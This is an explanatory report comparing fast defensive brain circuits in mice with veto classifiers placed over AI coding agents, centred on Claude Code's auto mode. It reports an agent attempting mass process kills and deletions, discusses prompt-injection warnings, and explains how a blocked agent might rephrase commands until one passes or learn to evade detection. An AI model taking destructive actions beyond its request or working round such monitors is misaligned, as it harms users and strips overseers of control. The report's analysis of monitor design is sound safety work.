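# What layered defensive circuits in brains suggest about veto modules for AI agents

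## The brain circuits and the machine modules being compared

Mammals, including mice and people, have fast defensive circuits below the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain that supports much of planning and flexible learning. When these circuits detect signs of danger, they can stop what the animal is doing or make some of its options less attractive. They can also stop responding to a particular alarm once the animal has learned that it doesn't signal danger. Builders of AI agents (programs in which a learned model carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software) now place separate checking components over those models to block dangerous commands. The two arrangements are superficially similar, and the practical question is whether research on the brain circuits can help engineers design and test the checking components.

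In *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), mice left a shared nest one at a time and walked down a straight arena, in most conditions towards water or sugar water at the far end. As a mouse neared the end, a dark disc expanded overhead to imitate a diving bird, which researchers call a looming stimulus. Over 3,862 trials with 140 mice, the animals ran for safety at once in 11.8% and after a pause in another 43.2%; they froze in 5.8% and did not react in 39.2%. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled from an overhead disc in 42 of 56 trials, with a median delay of 0.45 seconds.

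The machine case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent, Claude Code. During a long session inside the company, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a shared computing cluster runs its programs. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. A separate classifier, part of a feature called auto mode, flagged the commands before they ran, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Such errors can start from an ordinary request. In an example from the company's incident log, included in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" of some code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

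This report uses the same terms for brains and machines. The policy is the learned rule or model that chooses an agent's actions, including any planning. A veto module is separate from the policy, and it inspects a proposed action and can block it before it runs. An override replaces the policy's action with another, such as braking or fleeing. The fallback is what the system does after a block, such as stopping, trying another way, handing over to a backup controller, or asking a person.

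The mouse's defensive circuits override its foraging by stopping it and starting a run for shelter in one step. The classifier in Claude Code only blocks actions. It has no safe action to substitute, so it returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a person.

### From the eye to flight

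The pathway that makes the mouse run is short and begins in the retina, where *Off Starburst Amacrine Cells in the Retina Trigger Looming-Evoked Fear Responses* identifies one of the cell types involved. The retina's output cells connect directly to the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that detects approaching objects. Neurons there signal how threatening the disc is and excite neurons in the upper (dorsal) part of the periaqueductal gray (PAG), another midbrain region, which triggers freezing and flight. When that excitation passes a threshold, the animal flees. *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes* gives a recent summary of this pathway. Defensive reactions to a looming disc can start within 250 milliseconds. From this speed, Silva, Gross and Gräff (2016), in *The neural circuits of innate fear*, infer that little processing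 occurs between the eye and the midbrain's defence systems.

The PAG also produces defensive responses to threats that reach the brain by other routes. In early experiments that Silva and colleagues recount, electrical stimulation of the amygdala or hypothalamus produced fear responses, and damage to the PAG abolished them. Stimulating the PAG still produced responses after damage to the amygdala or hypothalamus. This asymmetry is the main reason for calling the PAG the final common path for defence. Its dorsal part produces mostly active responses such as escape, and its lower, ventrolateral part produces a more passive kind of freezing, with a slowed heart rate.

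The amygdala, a forebrain structure below the cortex, learns which cues predict harm and drives defensive reactions, including freezing, through the ventral PAG. *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* describes a pathway that carries visual threat signals from the superior colliculus to the amygdala through a relay in the thalamus. Silva and colleagues suggest that this longer pathway may produce freezing while the more direct one produces escape.

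The hypothalamus, at the base of the forebrain, combines smells and other signs of a predator with information about the body's state. Weak stimulation of one of its nuclei makes rodents freeze, and stronger stimulation makes them burst into activity. In *Dorsal premammillary projection to periaqueductal gray controls escape vigor*, Wang, Schuette and colleagues (2021) traced the vigour of escape to a connection from another hypothalamic nucleus to the periaqueductal gray (PAG). Rapid reactions to looming discs seem to bypass the hypothalamus.

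The hippocampus, which supports memory for places and events, sends the hypothalamus information about location and novelty. This could help an animal suit its response to its surroundings, for instance by running only when there is an escape route. Silva and colleagues noted in 2016 that nobody had tested this idea directly.

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, supports planning and impulse control. It sends fibres to the hypothalamus and the superior colliculus. Mice escape differently after receiving a shock they could not avoid, and *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity* links this change to the fibres that run to the colliculus.

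Signals also travel upwards. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats*, found that the PAG, supposedly an output station, can set off threat responses in the amygdala. Neuroscientists dispute whether "layered" is the right word for such a brain, but that matters less for the comparison with machines than the colliculus's direct input from the eye, which lets it respond without waiting for the cortex to identify what is there. Auto mode's classifier has only a partial equivalent of this direct input. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which keeps the agent from persuading it to approve a command. By August 2026 Anthropic had also given it independent information for certain commands. Before a command that could discard uncommitted changes to code,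 the classifier receives the current state of the repository, and before the agent sends code elsewhere, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

### The predatory imminence continuum

Flight is one of several defences, and an animal that fled from every rustle would starve. In 1988 the psychologists Fanselow and Lester proposed that prey choose among their defences according to how close they seem to be to being eaten, a scale they named the predatory imminence continuum. Closeness includes distance, time and probability. The kind of predator also matters. In an example from Fanselow Lab's *Predatory Imminence Continuum*, a gazelle runs from a lion sooner than from a hyena.

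*Timing and the transition between modes in the defensive behavior system* (Fanselow, Hoffman and Zhuravka, 2019) describes three defensive modes on the continuum. In the pre-encounter mode, the rat has not detected a predator, but one might appear. It stretches its body forward cautiously when leaving its nest and eats fewer, larger meals to reduce its time exposed. Once it detects a predator, it enters the post-encounter mode and freezes, usually beside a wall or object. Freezing works because movement makes prey easier for many predators to see and triggers their attack. The circa-strike mode covers the moments just before and during physical contact, when the rat screams, jumps, darts and struggles to get away.

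Accounts draw the boundaries between phases differently. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) adds a safe "preferred" phase at the start and begins circa-strike when the predator starts its pursuit, before any contact. The looming disc is hard to place because it never touches the mouse, yet it often triggers the flight that belongs to the far end of the scale. Li and colleagues did find a gradient within the reactions to the disc. Within 20 seconds of its appearance, 91.5% of the mice that froze had recovered, compared with 27.5% of those that ran after a pause and 16.2% of those that ran at once.

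The trigger that moves an animal from one mode to the next is less obvious than the scheme suggests. Fanselow and colleagues tested whether time alone causes the switch by giving rats a tone that ended in a foot shock after either 10 seconds or 3 minutes. Both tones produced freezing, with more of it for the short one, and only the shock itself set off a burst of activity. If a shorter wait meant a more imminent threat, the short tone should have caused jumping and darting.

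An animal's history also affects its response. Hoffman, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Anxiety, fear, panic*, gave some mice ten shocks in a chamber and later played white noise to them there. These mice burst into movement at the noise, while mice that had not been shocked barely reacted. The difference came from the state the animals started in, so a strict account of the alarm has to include that state as well as the stimulus.

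### Interrupt, bias and yield

A defensive circuit can relate to the animal's current plan in three ways. One is as an interrupt, which stops the plan, as when the shadow ends a mouse's walk towards water. The block on the mass deletion in Claude Code is also an interrupt.

A circuit or module biases a choice when it shifts the value of the options but leaves the choice open. A rat that eats fewer, larger meals in a dangerous place is still foraging, but the danger has changed how it forages. Auto mode has a probe that works this way. It scans the web pages and files that the agent fetches, and attaches a warning if any text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The agent then continues with the warning in its context.

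Reward can also bias defence, though not always in the expected direction. In Li and colleagues' experiments, once mice had some experience of a low-contrast disc, a better reward made them less likely to defend themselves. With a high-contrast disc, a better reward made them more likely to flee at once, which the researchers attribute to greater vigilance. Even a very fast escape can take account of such trade-offs and the layout of the surroundings. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* suggests that this is possible because the brain may do the necessary computation in advance and keep the answer ready.

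Learning can suppress the circuit. Many of the mice in Beijing changed their behaviour within ten encounters with the disc, though at widely varying speeds, and socially dominant mice habituated less than subordinate ones. Activity in the superior colliculus falls when the disc keeps returning, but *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* leaves open whether that fall suppresses escape.

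The closest machine example is auto mode's two-stage classifier. The first stage is a quick filter that errs towards blocking. When it raises an alarm, a slower second stage reasons about the same action and can cancel the alarm. This only partly counts as yielding, because the second stage applies a fixed procedure and, unlike the mouse, has not learned from earlier alarms in the session.

### False alarms and misses

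A false alarm is a block, or a defensive reaction, when there was no danger; its rate among harmless cases is the false-positive rate. A miss is a dangerous case that passes, and its rate among dangerous cases is the false-negative rate. Anthropic measured both on real commands. The harmless sample was 10,000 commands from employees' ordinary use, and the dangerous sample was 52 actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The company published percentages, which work out at roughly these counts:

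| | Blocked | Let through | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 43 | 9 (misses) | 52 | 17% false negatives |
| Harmless actions | 40 (false alarms) | 9,960 | 10,000 | 0.4% false positives |

The share of blocks that are justified depends on how common dangerous actions are in ordinary work. Anthropic collected the two samples separately and neither measures this, so the first column doesn't show that about half of all blocks are justified. The 17% is also rough, since one case more or less among 52 changes it by about two percentage points.

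Lowering the threshold, the strength of evidence at which the alarm acts, reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. The first-stage filter, which has a low threshold, misses only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but would block 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage removes nearly all of those false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through.

The same table is harder to fill in for the mice. Every disc in the laboratory is harmless, so strictly speaking every flight from one is a false alarm. Researchers usually score the reaction as if the disc were the predator it imitates, so they count ignoring it as a miss, though by the tenth disc a mouse may be right to stay put.

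### Which methods can show cause

In optogenetic silencing, researchers make chosen neurons carry a light-sensitive protein, then switch them off with light and see what changes. If an animal stops fleeing only while the light is on, those neurons help cause flight under the test conditions. With related proteins, researchers can instead excite neurons with light to test whether their activity is enough to produce the behaviour.

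Lesion studies examine behaviour after damage to a brain region. They can show cause when researchers make the damage themselves and compare the animals with intact ones. In such experiments, lesions of the superior colliculus weakened reactions to a sudden overhead stimulus. Damage from human disease or injury is harder to interpret because it is seldom confined to one region and the brain may have reorganised afterwards.

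Brain imaging, such as functional MRI, tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. It can show that a region is active during a threat but cannot by itself show that the region causes the response. Franklin (2019), in *Recent Advancements Surrounding the Role of the Periaqueductal Gray*, reports that optogenetics and related techniques have separated the functions of different parts of the periaqueductal gray (PAG) in rodents, while the evidence in people is mainly images of the PAG becoming active when a threat is imminent. Direct stimulation of the human brain is a rare exception, and Silva and colleagues cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the ventromedial hypothalamus brought on panic attacks.

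## Theory of interrupts and alarm thresholds

An alarm that stops a plan is useful only if the planner would otherwise continue for too long. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, explained in 1967 why a capable planner might do so. Later theorists asked how accurate such an alarm could be and whether it should have final authority over the plan. Others worked out how much evidence of danger should trigger it.

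### Simon's argument for an interrupt

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, assumed that the brain is basically a serial processor that can work on only a few items in any tenth of a second. Such a processor can carry out a long plan by breaking it into routines. In his example, a plan to walk to the 1400 block calls one routine for walking a block and another for crossing an intersection, and these call simpler steps. Everything the system does at a given moment serves the plan's overall goal.

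A serial system can still meet several needs by queuing them. A routine ends when it reaches its goal, comes close enough, runs out of time or has tried all its methods, and the system then turns to the next goal. For this to work, Simon argued, the needs together must take up only a small part of the available time, and each must arise well before it becomes critical. Hunger, for example, has to begin early enough for the body's reserves to last through the search for food.

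Danger often breaks the second condition, because an animal that finishes its current task before attending to a predator may be killed. Simon therefore set two requirements for an interrupt system. Some processing must run almost continuously alongside the main plan to detect urgent conditions. This processing must also be able to stop the plan, either for good or until the emergency is over.

Simon identified this interrupt with much of what people call emotion. A bodily need, a memory that arouses anxiety, or an outside event such as a loud noise can trigger it. The response may be elaborate, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft and goes through a whole sequence of actions. Simon's mechanism acts as an override, since it stops the current goal and supplies the next one.

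He thought most interruptions help the organism. They become disruptive when an intense stimulus persists and keeps interrupting the response it set off. A veto module could cause the same trouble if it blocked a dangerous command and then blocked each command the agent issued to repair the damage.

Learning usually reduces the need for interruption. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road, while a practised one keeps their balance as part of the same activity. People also get better at responding to interruptions, so their responses cause fewer new ones. But if a person is interrupted and still fails to meet the need that prompted the interruption, the painful result can make their next response hastier and less suitable.

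Simon's argument supports having a noticing process but doesn't show that it must be a separate component. He allowed that a single serial processor could switch rapidly between noticing and planning, so an agent that regularly paused to check its own work could meet his requirements. Separation needs another justification, such as the risk that a faulty planner will also misjudge its own plans. An agent also has an option that a mouse under a looming disc lacks, because it can wait for a check to finish before it runs a command. It still needs a true interrupt when a command is already running or when events outside its control require a response before a check can finish.

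### Sloman's fast and fallible alarms

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, expected fast interrupt mechanisms to make mistakes. *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) restates an argument he and Monica Croucher made in 1981 that an intelligent robot with limited resources in a fast-changing environment needs mechanisms that can interrupt its other processes. One kind, which he called an alarm, matches signals from many parts of the system against patterns and can reorganise the whole system very quickly. Speed leaves little room for analysis, so he described the interrupting process as "fast and therefore relatively stupid".

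Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, explained that a purely reactive mechanism can't represent several possible actions, evaluate them and choose one before acting. It responds as soon as its trigger conditions hold, unless another mechanism inhibits it. A reactive alarm will therefore go off on harmless occasions when it detects a pattern that often accompanies danger, and it will miss a danger that fits no stored pattern. Training can extend the range of patterns but doesn't add the ability to compare actions in advance.

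Frequent alarms would also keep the planner from finishing anything. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes a fallible filter that could protect it. Each new goal has an "insistence", a quick, rough estimate of its importance and urgency, and the filter may keep less insistent goals from reaching the planner. The filter's threshold can vary, so a system in the middle of a delicate task could shut out more interruptions.

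Sloman differed from Simon over emotion. He held that intelligence under these conditions requires the interrupting mechanism, and that emotional states are a possible side effect of it. He complained that many readers had taken the 1981 paper to claim that intelligence requires emotions. On his account, an engineer can build the alarm mechanism without having to build in anything like fear.

### Suppression from above and a veto from below

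Simon and Sloman left open how to resolve a conflict between a simple mechanism and a sophisticated one. The best-known answer in robotics is the subsumption architecture, which Brooks (1986) introduced in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. Its lowest layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the next makes it wander, and a third selects distant places and steers the robot toward them. Each layer consists of small modules that send messages along wires. A higher layer takes control by feeding its own message into a lower module and blocking that module's usual input for a set time. The lower layer keeps running throughout, and its commands take effect again if the higher layer doesn't produce a command in time.

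A veto module over an AI agent reverses this order, because the simpler component can overrule the more capable one. Brooks's robot does, however, contain a veto by a lower layer. In the lowest layer, a module called Collide checks a map built from sonar readings and sends a halt signal whenever something is dead ahead. The wandering layer can replace the commands of another low-level module, Runaway, which turns the robot away from nearby objects, but Brooks described no way for a higher layer to suppress the halt. This mixture may explain why lecture notes by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016) give lower layers precedence over higher ones, which fits the halt signal but not Brooks's general scheme.

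The robot ran for several hours without hitting anything, although the moving obstacles approached slowly. With only the lowest layer active, two people could herd it almost anywhere, even through doors or between rows of disk drives. Anyone who can trigger an override at will can use it to steer the machine. If the module can only block actions, an attacker who triggers it has less control but can still stop the work.

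When faulty sonar readings led the robot to choose a goal beyond a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall could cancel out, leaving the robot motionless. As a fallback, another module detected that it was idle and started a search for a new path.

In *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates* (1999), Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney argued that the rat's defences resemble Brooks's design. The spinal cord pulls a paw away from something hot, and the hindbrain produces the startle reflex. The midbrain circuits for freezing and flight sit above these, and the amygdala sits above the midbrain. When surgeons remove the forebrain above the hypothalamus, the midbrain defences still work, but they respond to any suitable trigger, whether or not the reaction makes sense in the situation. The intact forebrain must therefore hold them back much of the time.

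Studies of extinction, the decline of a learned fear when its cue no longer brings harm, supported the same conclusion. In experiments that Prescott and colleagues describe, animals learned to fear a tone paired with a shock, then gradually stopped reacting once the shocks ended. After damage to the frontal cortex, the fear returned at full strength on the first trial. The researchers took this as evidence that the cortex had been suppressing the old association, which had survived in the amygdala.

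A brain organised this way lets the more capable system silence the alarm, which suits an animal whose cortex has learned that a sound is harmless. It is a poor model for a veto module if the policy's judgement is in doubt, because a mistaken policy could silence its own alarm. In auto mode, the power to silence the alarm stays outside the agent, with the classifier's second stage.

Prescott and colleagues also doubted that suppression between layers could settle every conflict. They proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures, act as a central switch. Competing systems send it signals, and the one with the strongest support gains control of the muscles. One advantage is that a central switch needs fewer connections. If each of n systems must inhibit every other, the brain needs n(n − 1) connections, or 90 for ten systems. With a central switch it needs 2n, or 20. Such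 a switch could also give defence priority without giving it an absolute veto.

### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divided the brain differently, by whether a region learns its contents from scratch during life. In his 2022 essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he put the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum in a learning subsystem, along with most of the amygdala, even though it lies below the cortex. He estimated that this subsystem makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes largely specify.

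The steering subsystem produces innate reflexes and supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. It does some of its own sensory processing, including in the superior colliculus. It also receives predictions from the learning subsystem, for instance that the body will soon need to prepare for danger. Byrnes proposed that the steering subsystem usually acts on these predictions but can override them when it has direct evidence. The later evidence then acts as a training signal that corrects the prediction.

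This division matters for AI because Byrnes thinks future systems could have a similar structure, with a powerful learned part and a much smaller part that programmers write. In his view, the learned part could become as capable as a person without acquiring human motives, since those depend heavily on innate drives. He therefore wants neuroscientists to work out how the steering subsystem produces social feelings such as compassion, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to design a safe artificial counterpart.

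His account also shows how rewards differ from vetoes. A reward changes what the learned system will try next time, while a veto by itself stops only the present action. If developers train the policy to avoid vetoes, they make the veto module part of the reward, and the policy may learn to avoid detection as well as danger, or only detection.

The account depends on a disputed claim about how much of the brain starts without useful content. The signals that Kim and colleagues traced from the periaqueductal gray (PAG) up to the amygdala are compatible with his idea that older circuits train newer ones, but they don't show that the amygdala learns everything from scratch.

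### The threshold for a defensive act

Prescott and colleagues held that defence should be able to dominate even when its trigger is weak. Comparing the losses from false alarms and missed threats shows how weak that trigger can be.

Suppose that a defensive act costs C whether or not there is danger, and that it always works. If the animal does nothing and the danger is real, it loses L. Let p be the probability of danger given what the animal has seen or heard. Acting costs C, and doing nothing costs pL on average. The animal should act when pL is greater than C, which means when

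p > C/L.

If L is a thousand times C, a probability just above one in a thousand is enough to justify the defence. A defence that works only half the time saves half as much, so the threshold doubles.

Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who studies the evolution of emotions, called the result the smoke-detector principle. People tolerate a detector that goes off over burnt toast because they want it to catch every real fire. In *Good Reasons for Bad Feelings* (2019), he imagined someone near a watering hole who hears a noise that could come from a lion or a monkey. Running away uses 100 calories. Staying when there is a lion means losing 100,000, roughly what the lion would gain by eating the person. Running is therefore worthwhile when the probability of a lion is above 100/100,000, or one in a thousand. Nesse concluded that 999 out of 1,000 panics would be false alarms and still be normal.

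That proportion is exact only for noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so the average alarm is right more often than that. An invented case with Nesse's costs shows that most alarms can still be false. Suppose that a large group of people hears 100,000 noises:

- 90,000 are faint, and 9 of them come from lions.
- 9,000 are moderate, and 18 come from lions.
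- 1,000 are loud, and 50 come from lions.

| When people run | Flights | False alarms | Lions missed | Total cost in calories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every noise | 100,000 | 99,923 | 0 | 10.0 million |
| At moderate and loud noises | 10,000 | 9,932 | 9 | 1.9 million |
| At loud noises only | 1,000 | 950 | 27 | 2.8 million |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 77 | 7.7 million |

The best rule is to run at moderate and loud noises, even though 99.3% of the flights are unnecessary. Running only at loud noises would prevent almost 9,000 false alarms, but the harm from 18 extra encounters with lions would outweigh the saved effort. The best rule also leaves nine lions undetected, because the effort of running at every faint noise would outweigh the harm from those nine encounters.

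A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't show whether an alarm is set well or badly. A well-set alarm can produce a high share, and running at every noise produces an even higher one. Judging the setting requires knowing how much harm false alarms and missed threats cause, and how likely danger is at each level of evidence.

### A veto that costs nothing when it is right

Flight uses energy even when the predator is real. A justified veto can be free, because nobody loses anything when a destructive command fails to run. If a block costs C only when the action was harmless, its average cost is (1 − p)C. Letting the action through still costs pL on average. The module should block when pL exceeds (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

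p > C/(C + L).

With Nesse's figures, the threshold only moves from one in 1,000 to one in 1,001. The difference grows as C and L get closer. If C equals L, fleeing never has a net benefit, but a veto module should block any action that is more likely to be dangerous than harmless. Real vetoes often fall between the two rules, because even a justified block can take up someone's time.

C depends partly on the fallback. A mistaken block disrupts the work only a little if the agent quickly finds another way to do the job, and much more if the work stops overnight until a person can approve it. A less disruptive fallback therefore justifies a lower threshold. The same interruption is also more disruptive at some moments than at others, which is a reason for the variable filter that Beaudoin and Sloman described.

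The threshold applies to the probability of danger after the module has examined the action. That probability depends partly on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that an action is dangerous divided by the probability that it is harmless. The odds after examination equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the observed evidence is among dangerous actions than among harmless ones. With a base rate of b, the module should block when

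likelihood ratio > (C/L) × (1 − b)/b.

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the module should block when the evidence is at least about ten times as common among dangerous actions as among safe ones. If only one in a million is dangerous, the evidence must be about 1,000 times as common. If one in 100 is dangerous, the required ratio falls to about 0.1, so the module should block unless the evidence is more than roughly ten times as common among safe actions.

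The harm from each kind of error is the same in all three cases, yet a cutoff that suits ordinary office work may be far too lenient for an agent that an attacker is trying to hijack. A cutoff chosen on a test set full of dangerous actions may also block too much in ordinary use.

### When prey should flee

The threshold rule describes a decision made at a single moment, but a predator usually approaches over time. In *The Economics of Fleeing from Predators* (1986), the behavioural ecologists Ronald Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill argued that prey often see a predator well before they run. Staying becomes riskier as the predator gets closer, while leaving early means giving up food or a chance to mate. They proposed that the prey should flee at the distance where the harm it risks by staying grows to equal the loss from leaving.

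In the notation above, p depends on distance, and the prey should run when p(d) × L reaches C. Suppose a fatal attack is certain at zero distance and its probability halves with every five metres. With Nesse's costs, the prey should run when the predator is about 50 metres away. If a richer patch of food doubles the cost of leaving, the prey should wait until the predator is about 45 metres away.

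The model predicts that prey flee sooner when they are far from shelter and later when they have more to lose by leaving. Theodore Stankowich and Daniel Blumstein's review of field studies, *Fear in Animals* (2005), supported the first prediction. In experiments that Prescott and colleagues reviewed, wild rats typically froze when a threat was more than 10 metres away and fled when it was between 5 and 10 metres away if they had an escape route.

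The reward effects that Li and colleagues found in mice fit the second prediction only for the faint disc. The simple model does not include the extra vigilance that may explain the opposite result with the dark disc.

William Cooper and William Frederick criticised the model's stopping point in 2007. Prey that run when the two costs are equal only break even, and they may do better by fleeing at the distance with the best expected outcome. The C/L rule has a related limit, because it compares acting now with not acting at all and leaves out waiting for more evidence. Waiting lets a predator get closer to an animal, but a veto module can often hold a command at little risk while it gathers information, as auto mode does when it checks the state of a code repository.

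### What the formulas assume

All these rules need values for C and L. Nesse could express both in calories, but a company would have to compare an employee's wasted minutes with the loss of a database or a leak of private data. If it underestimates L by a factor of ten, its threshold will be about ten times too high whenever L is much larger than C. The harm from one false alarm may also depend on how many came before it. People who have dismissed dozens of needless warnings may stop reading them and miss a justified one.

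The rules also assume a stable environment. A fixed estimate of the danger would keep a mouse running from a disc that had proved harmless many times. It would also make a veto module intervene too rarely when danger suddenly becomes more common, for example when an agent opens a web page that contains hostile instructions. A module that updates its estimate can adjust, but an attacker could lower that estimate by sending many harmless requests first.

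The assumption that transfers least well to AI agents is that the planner doesn't respond to the alarm. The monkey in Nesse's example doesn't make a quieter noise because the last one caused a panic, but a blocked agent may try again in another form. If a veto module misses 10% of dangerous attempts and its errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five attempts will pass. Errors on similar commands are rarely independent, so the true figure could be lower, or higher if the agent uses each refusal to find a form that the module misses. A policy that learns from overrides can also change which actions it proposes, so the base rate in the formula then depends partly on the veto.

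## Experiments in mice on how escape is triggered

In the formulas above, the threshold is a number that someone chooses. Neuroscientists have traced something like this threshold in mice to a short chain of cells running from the eye to the midbrain. By switching some of those cells on and off, they have made mice more or less likely to run from the same stimulus.

### From the retina to a run

The retina's signal first reaches the upper layers of the superior colliculus. Some neurons there respond to movement in any direction, but most strongly to an object on a collision course with the eye. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018) recorded these neurons in nine anaesthetised mice while a virtual ball approached. When the neurons began to respond depended on the ball's size and speed, and their response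 peaked close to the moment of collision.

The signal then passes through the deeper layers of the colliculus to the dorsal PAG. The main account of this step is *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, which Dominic Evans, Tiago Branco and colleagues published in 2018. They exposed mice to threats of varying strength while the animals explored an arena with a shelter. They recorded excitatory neurons in both regions with calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens as a neuron fires, and used light to change the neurons' activity. A summary from NeuroCure, a neuroscience research centre in Berlin, describes a model that fits the animals' behaviour and calculates how far the threat level is from an escape threshold.

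The colliculus does the graded part of this calculation. According to *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, a single synapse links it to the PAG circuit that starts an escape. A faint disc can raise activity in the colliculus without making the mouse move, while a darker one raises it enough to push the PAG neurons over their firing threshold, and the mouse runs. The response still varies in strength after that, since the excitatory PAG neurons are more active during faster escapes.

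The timing of neural activity fits this account. *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity* reports recordings of 1,395 units, each roughly one neuron, in the colliculus of 31 mice. Of these units, 1,115 fired more around sudden accelerations, and 87% of those began to do so before the mouse sped up. But a neuron that fires before a run might be starting it or only preparing the head and eyes for it, so timing alone can't establish cause.

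### How many cells have to fire

More recent work from Branco's laboratory has changed the understanding of the threshold. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026) describes electrical recordings from individual PAG neurons in mice exploring a light platform that hovered on an air table. The neurons were quiet during exploration, yet they needed thousands of times less input to fire than cells in other parts of the brain.

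The researchers think the colliculus keeps these sensitive cells from reacting to things like rustling leaves by filtering out most harmless signals before they reach the PAG. But some PAG neurons also fired at a threat when the mouse stayed where it was. The team then recorded hundreds of neurons at once and found that escapes differed from non-escapes in how many neurons fired, but not in how strongly any one neuron responded. The decision to escape therefore depends on the group, and a few stray responses needn't trigger it.

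The PAG responded in the same way to threatening sounds and sights, so the command to escape seems to carry no information about what caused the alarm. The researchers don't yet know how many cells must fire to trigger an escape or how the brain sets that number. They expect hunger, surroundings and experience to change it.

The PAG also receives signals from the hypothalamus and the cortex. *Presynaptic temporal dynamics flexibly set input weights in the mouse escape circuit*, a preprint from May 2026, found that an input's influence depends mainly on the timing of its activity and much less on its pathway. Rapid bursts are especially effective at triggering escape. A wiring diagram alone is therefore not enough to predict which signal will prevail.

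### A brake that is always on

Inhibitory neurons within the dorsal PAG also affect how readily a mouse runs. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, found that in slices of brain tissue these neurons fired about five times a second and kept firing after the researchers blocked their inputs. In the same region, 39 of 42 excitatory neurons were silent. Activating the inhibitory neurons with light directly inhibited 85% of the excitatory neurons tested.

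The researchers then recorded the inhibitory neurons in eight freely moving mice. In the typical mouse, about half the active cells changed their activity around an escape. Among these, 49 became less active as the escape began, which would reduce the inhibition of the excitatory neurons. Another 74 became more active during the run and peaked as it ended.

To test whether these changes affected escape, the team used light to control the inhibitory neurons. When they excited the neurons as a threat appeared, the probability of escape fell from 0.88 to 0.13. The same stimulation had no effect if it ended just as the threat began. Silencing the neurons while a faint disc was visible raised the probability from 0.28 to 0.78.

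The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. Exciting the neurons might have prevented escape by generally disrupting the region, but that wouldn't explain why silencing them made escape more likely. Neither exciting nor silencing the neurons affected how fast the mice walked when there was no threat.

The same neurons also help end the run. When the researchers excited them after an escape had started, mice often stopped before reaching the shelter. When the researchers silenced the neurons, mice often ran past their usual stopping place, and the average escape lengthened from 49.9 to 69.4 centimetres. Stempel and colleagues could not tell whether separate groups of neurons control starting and stopping. They also left open whether a change in the neurons' baseline firing explains how mice learn to suppress escape.

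### Running or freezing

A mouse that detects a threat may freeze as well as flee, and its brain has to prevent the two responses from interfering. In the 2018 experiments by Congping Shang and colleagues, 44 of 58 male mice ran from a disc and then froze, while the other 14 froze immediately. The mice that ran set off after about 0.15 seconds, ran for half a second and stayed still for about 28 seconds. Because the reactions weakened quickly with repetition, each mouse in the later tests saw the disc in only one trial.

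The colliculus neurons in this study send signals along two routes. One leads to the parabigeminal nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the midbrain, and the other to the lateral posterior nucleus of the thalamus. Very few of the neurons connect to both. The researchers stimulated each route with light in 15 mice. Stimulating the parabigeminal route made the mice run and then freeze, while stimulating the thalamic route made them freeze immediately.

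Both target areas became active when a mouse saw the disc, whichever way it reacted, so activity in one of them did not predict the response. Silencing the parabigeminal nucleus kept any mouse from running first, whereas silencing the thalamic nucleus made all of them run first. Making the parabigeminal cells easier to excite increased the share of mice that ran from 67% to 100%, and doing the same to the thalamic cells increased the share that only froze from 27% to 60%. The researchers concluded that the two routes compete to determine the response.

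They have weaker evidence that the colliculus neurons at the start of both routes are essential. When they blocked these neurons' output, 17 of 27 mice still ran first, compared with 19 of 27 in the control group. The treated mice ran more slowly and froze less completely, so the block only weakened both responses. Other cells in the colliculus can presumably carry enough of the signal to trigger both.

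The routes may also be less separate than the stimulation tests suggest. The parabigeminal nucleus sends strong connections back to the colliculus (*A specialized reciprocal connectivity*, 2020), so stimulating the nucleus could cause escape partly by activating the colliculus.

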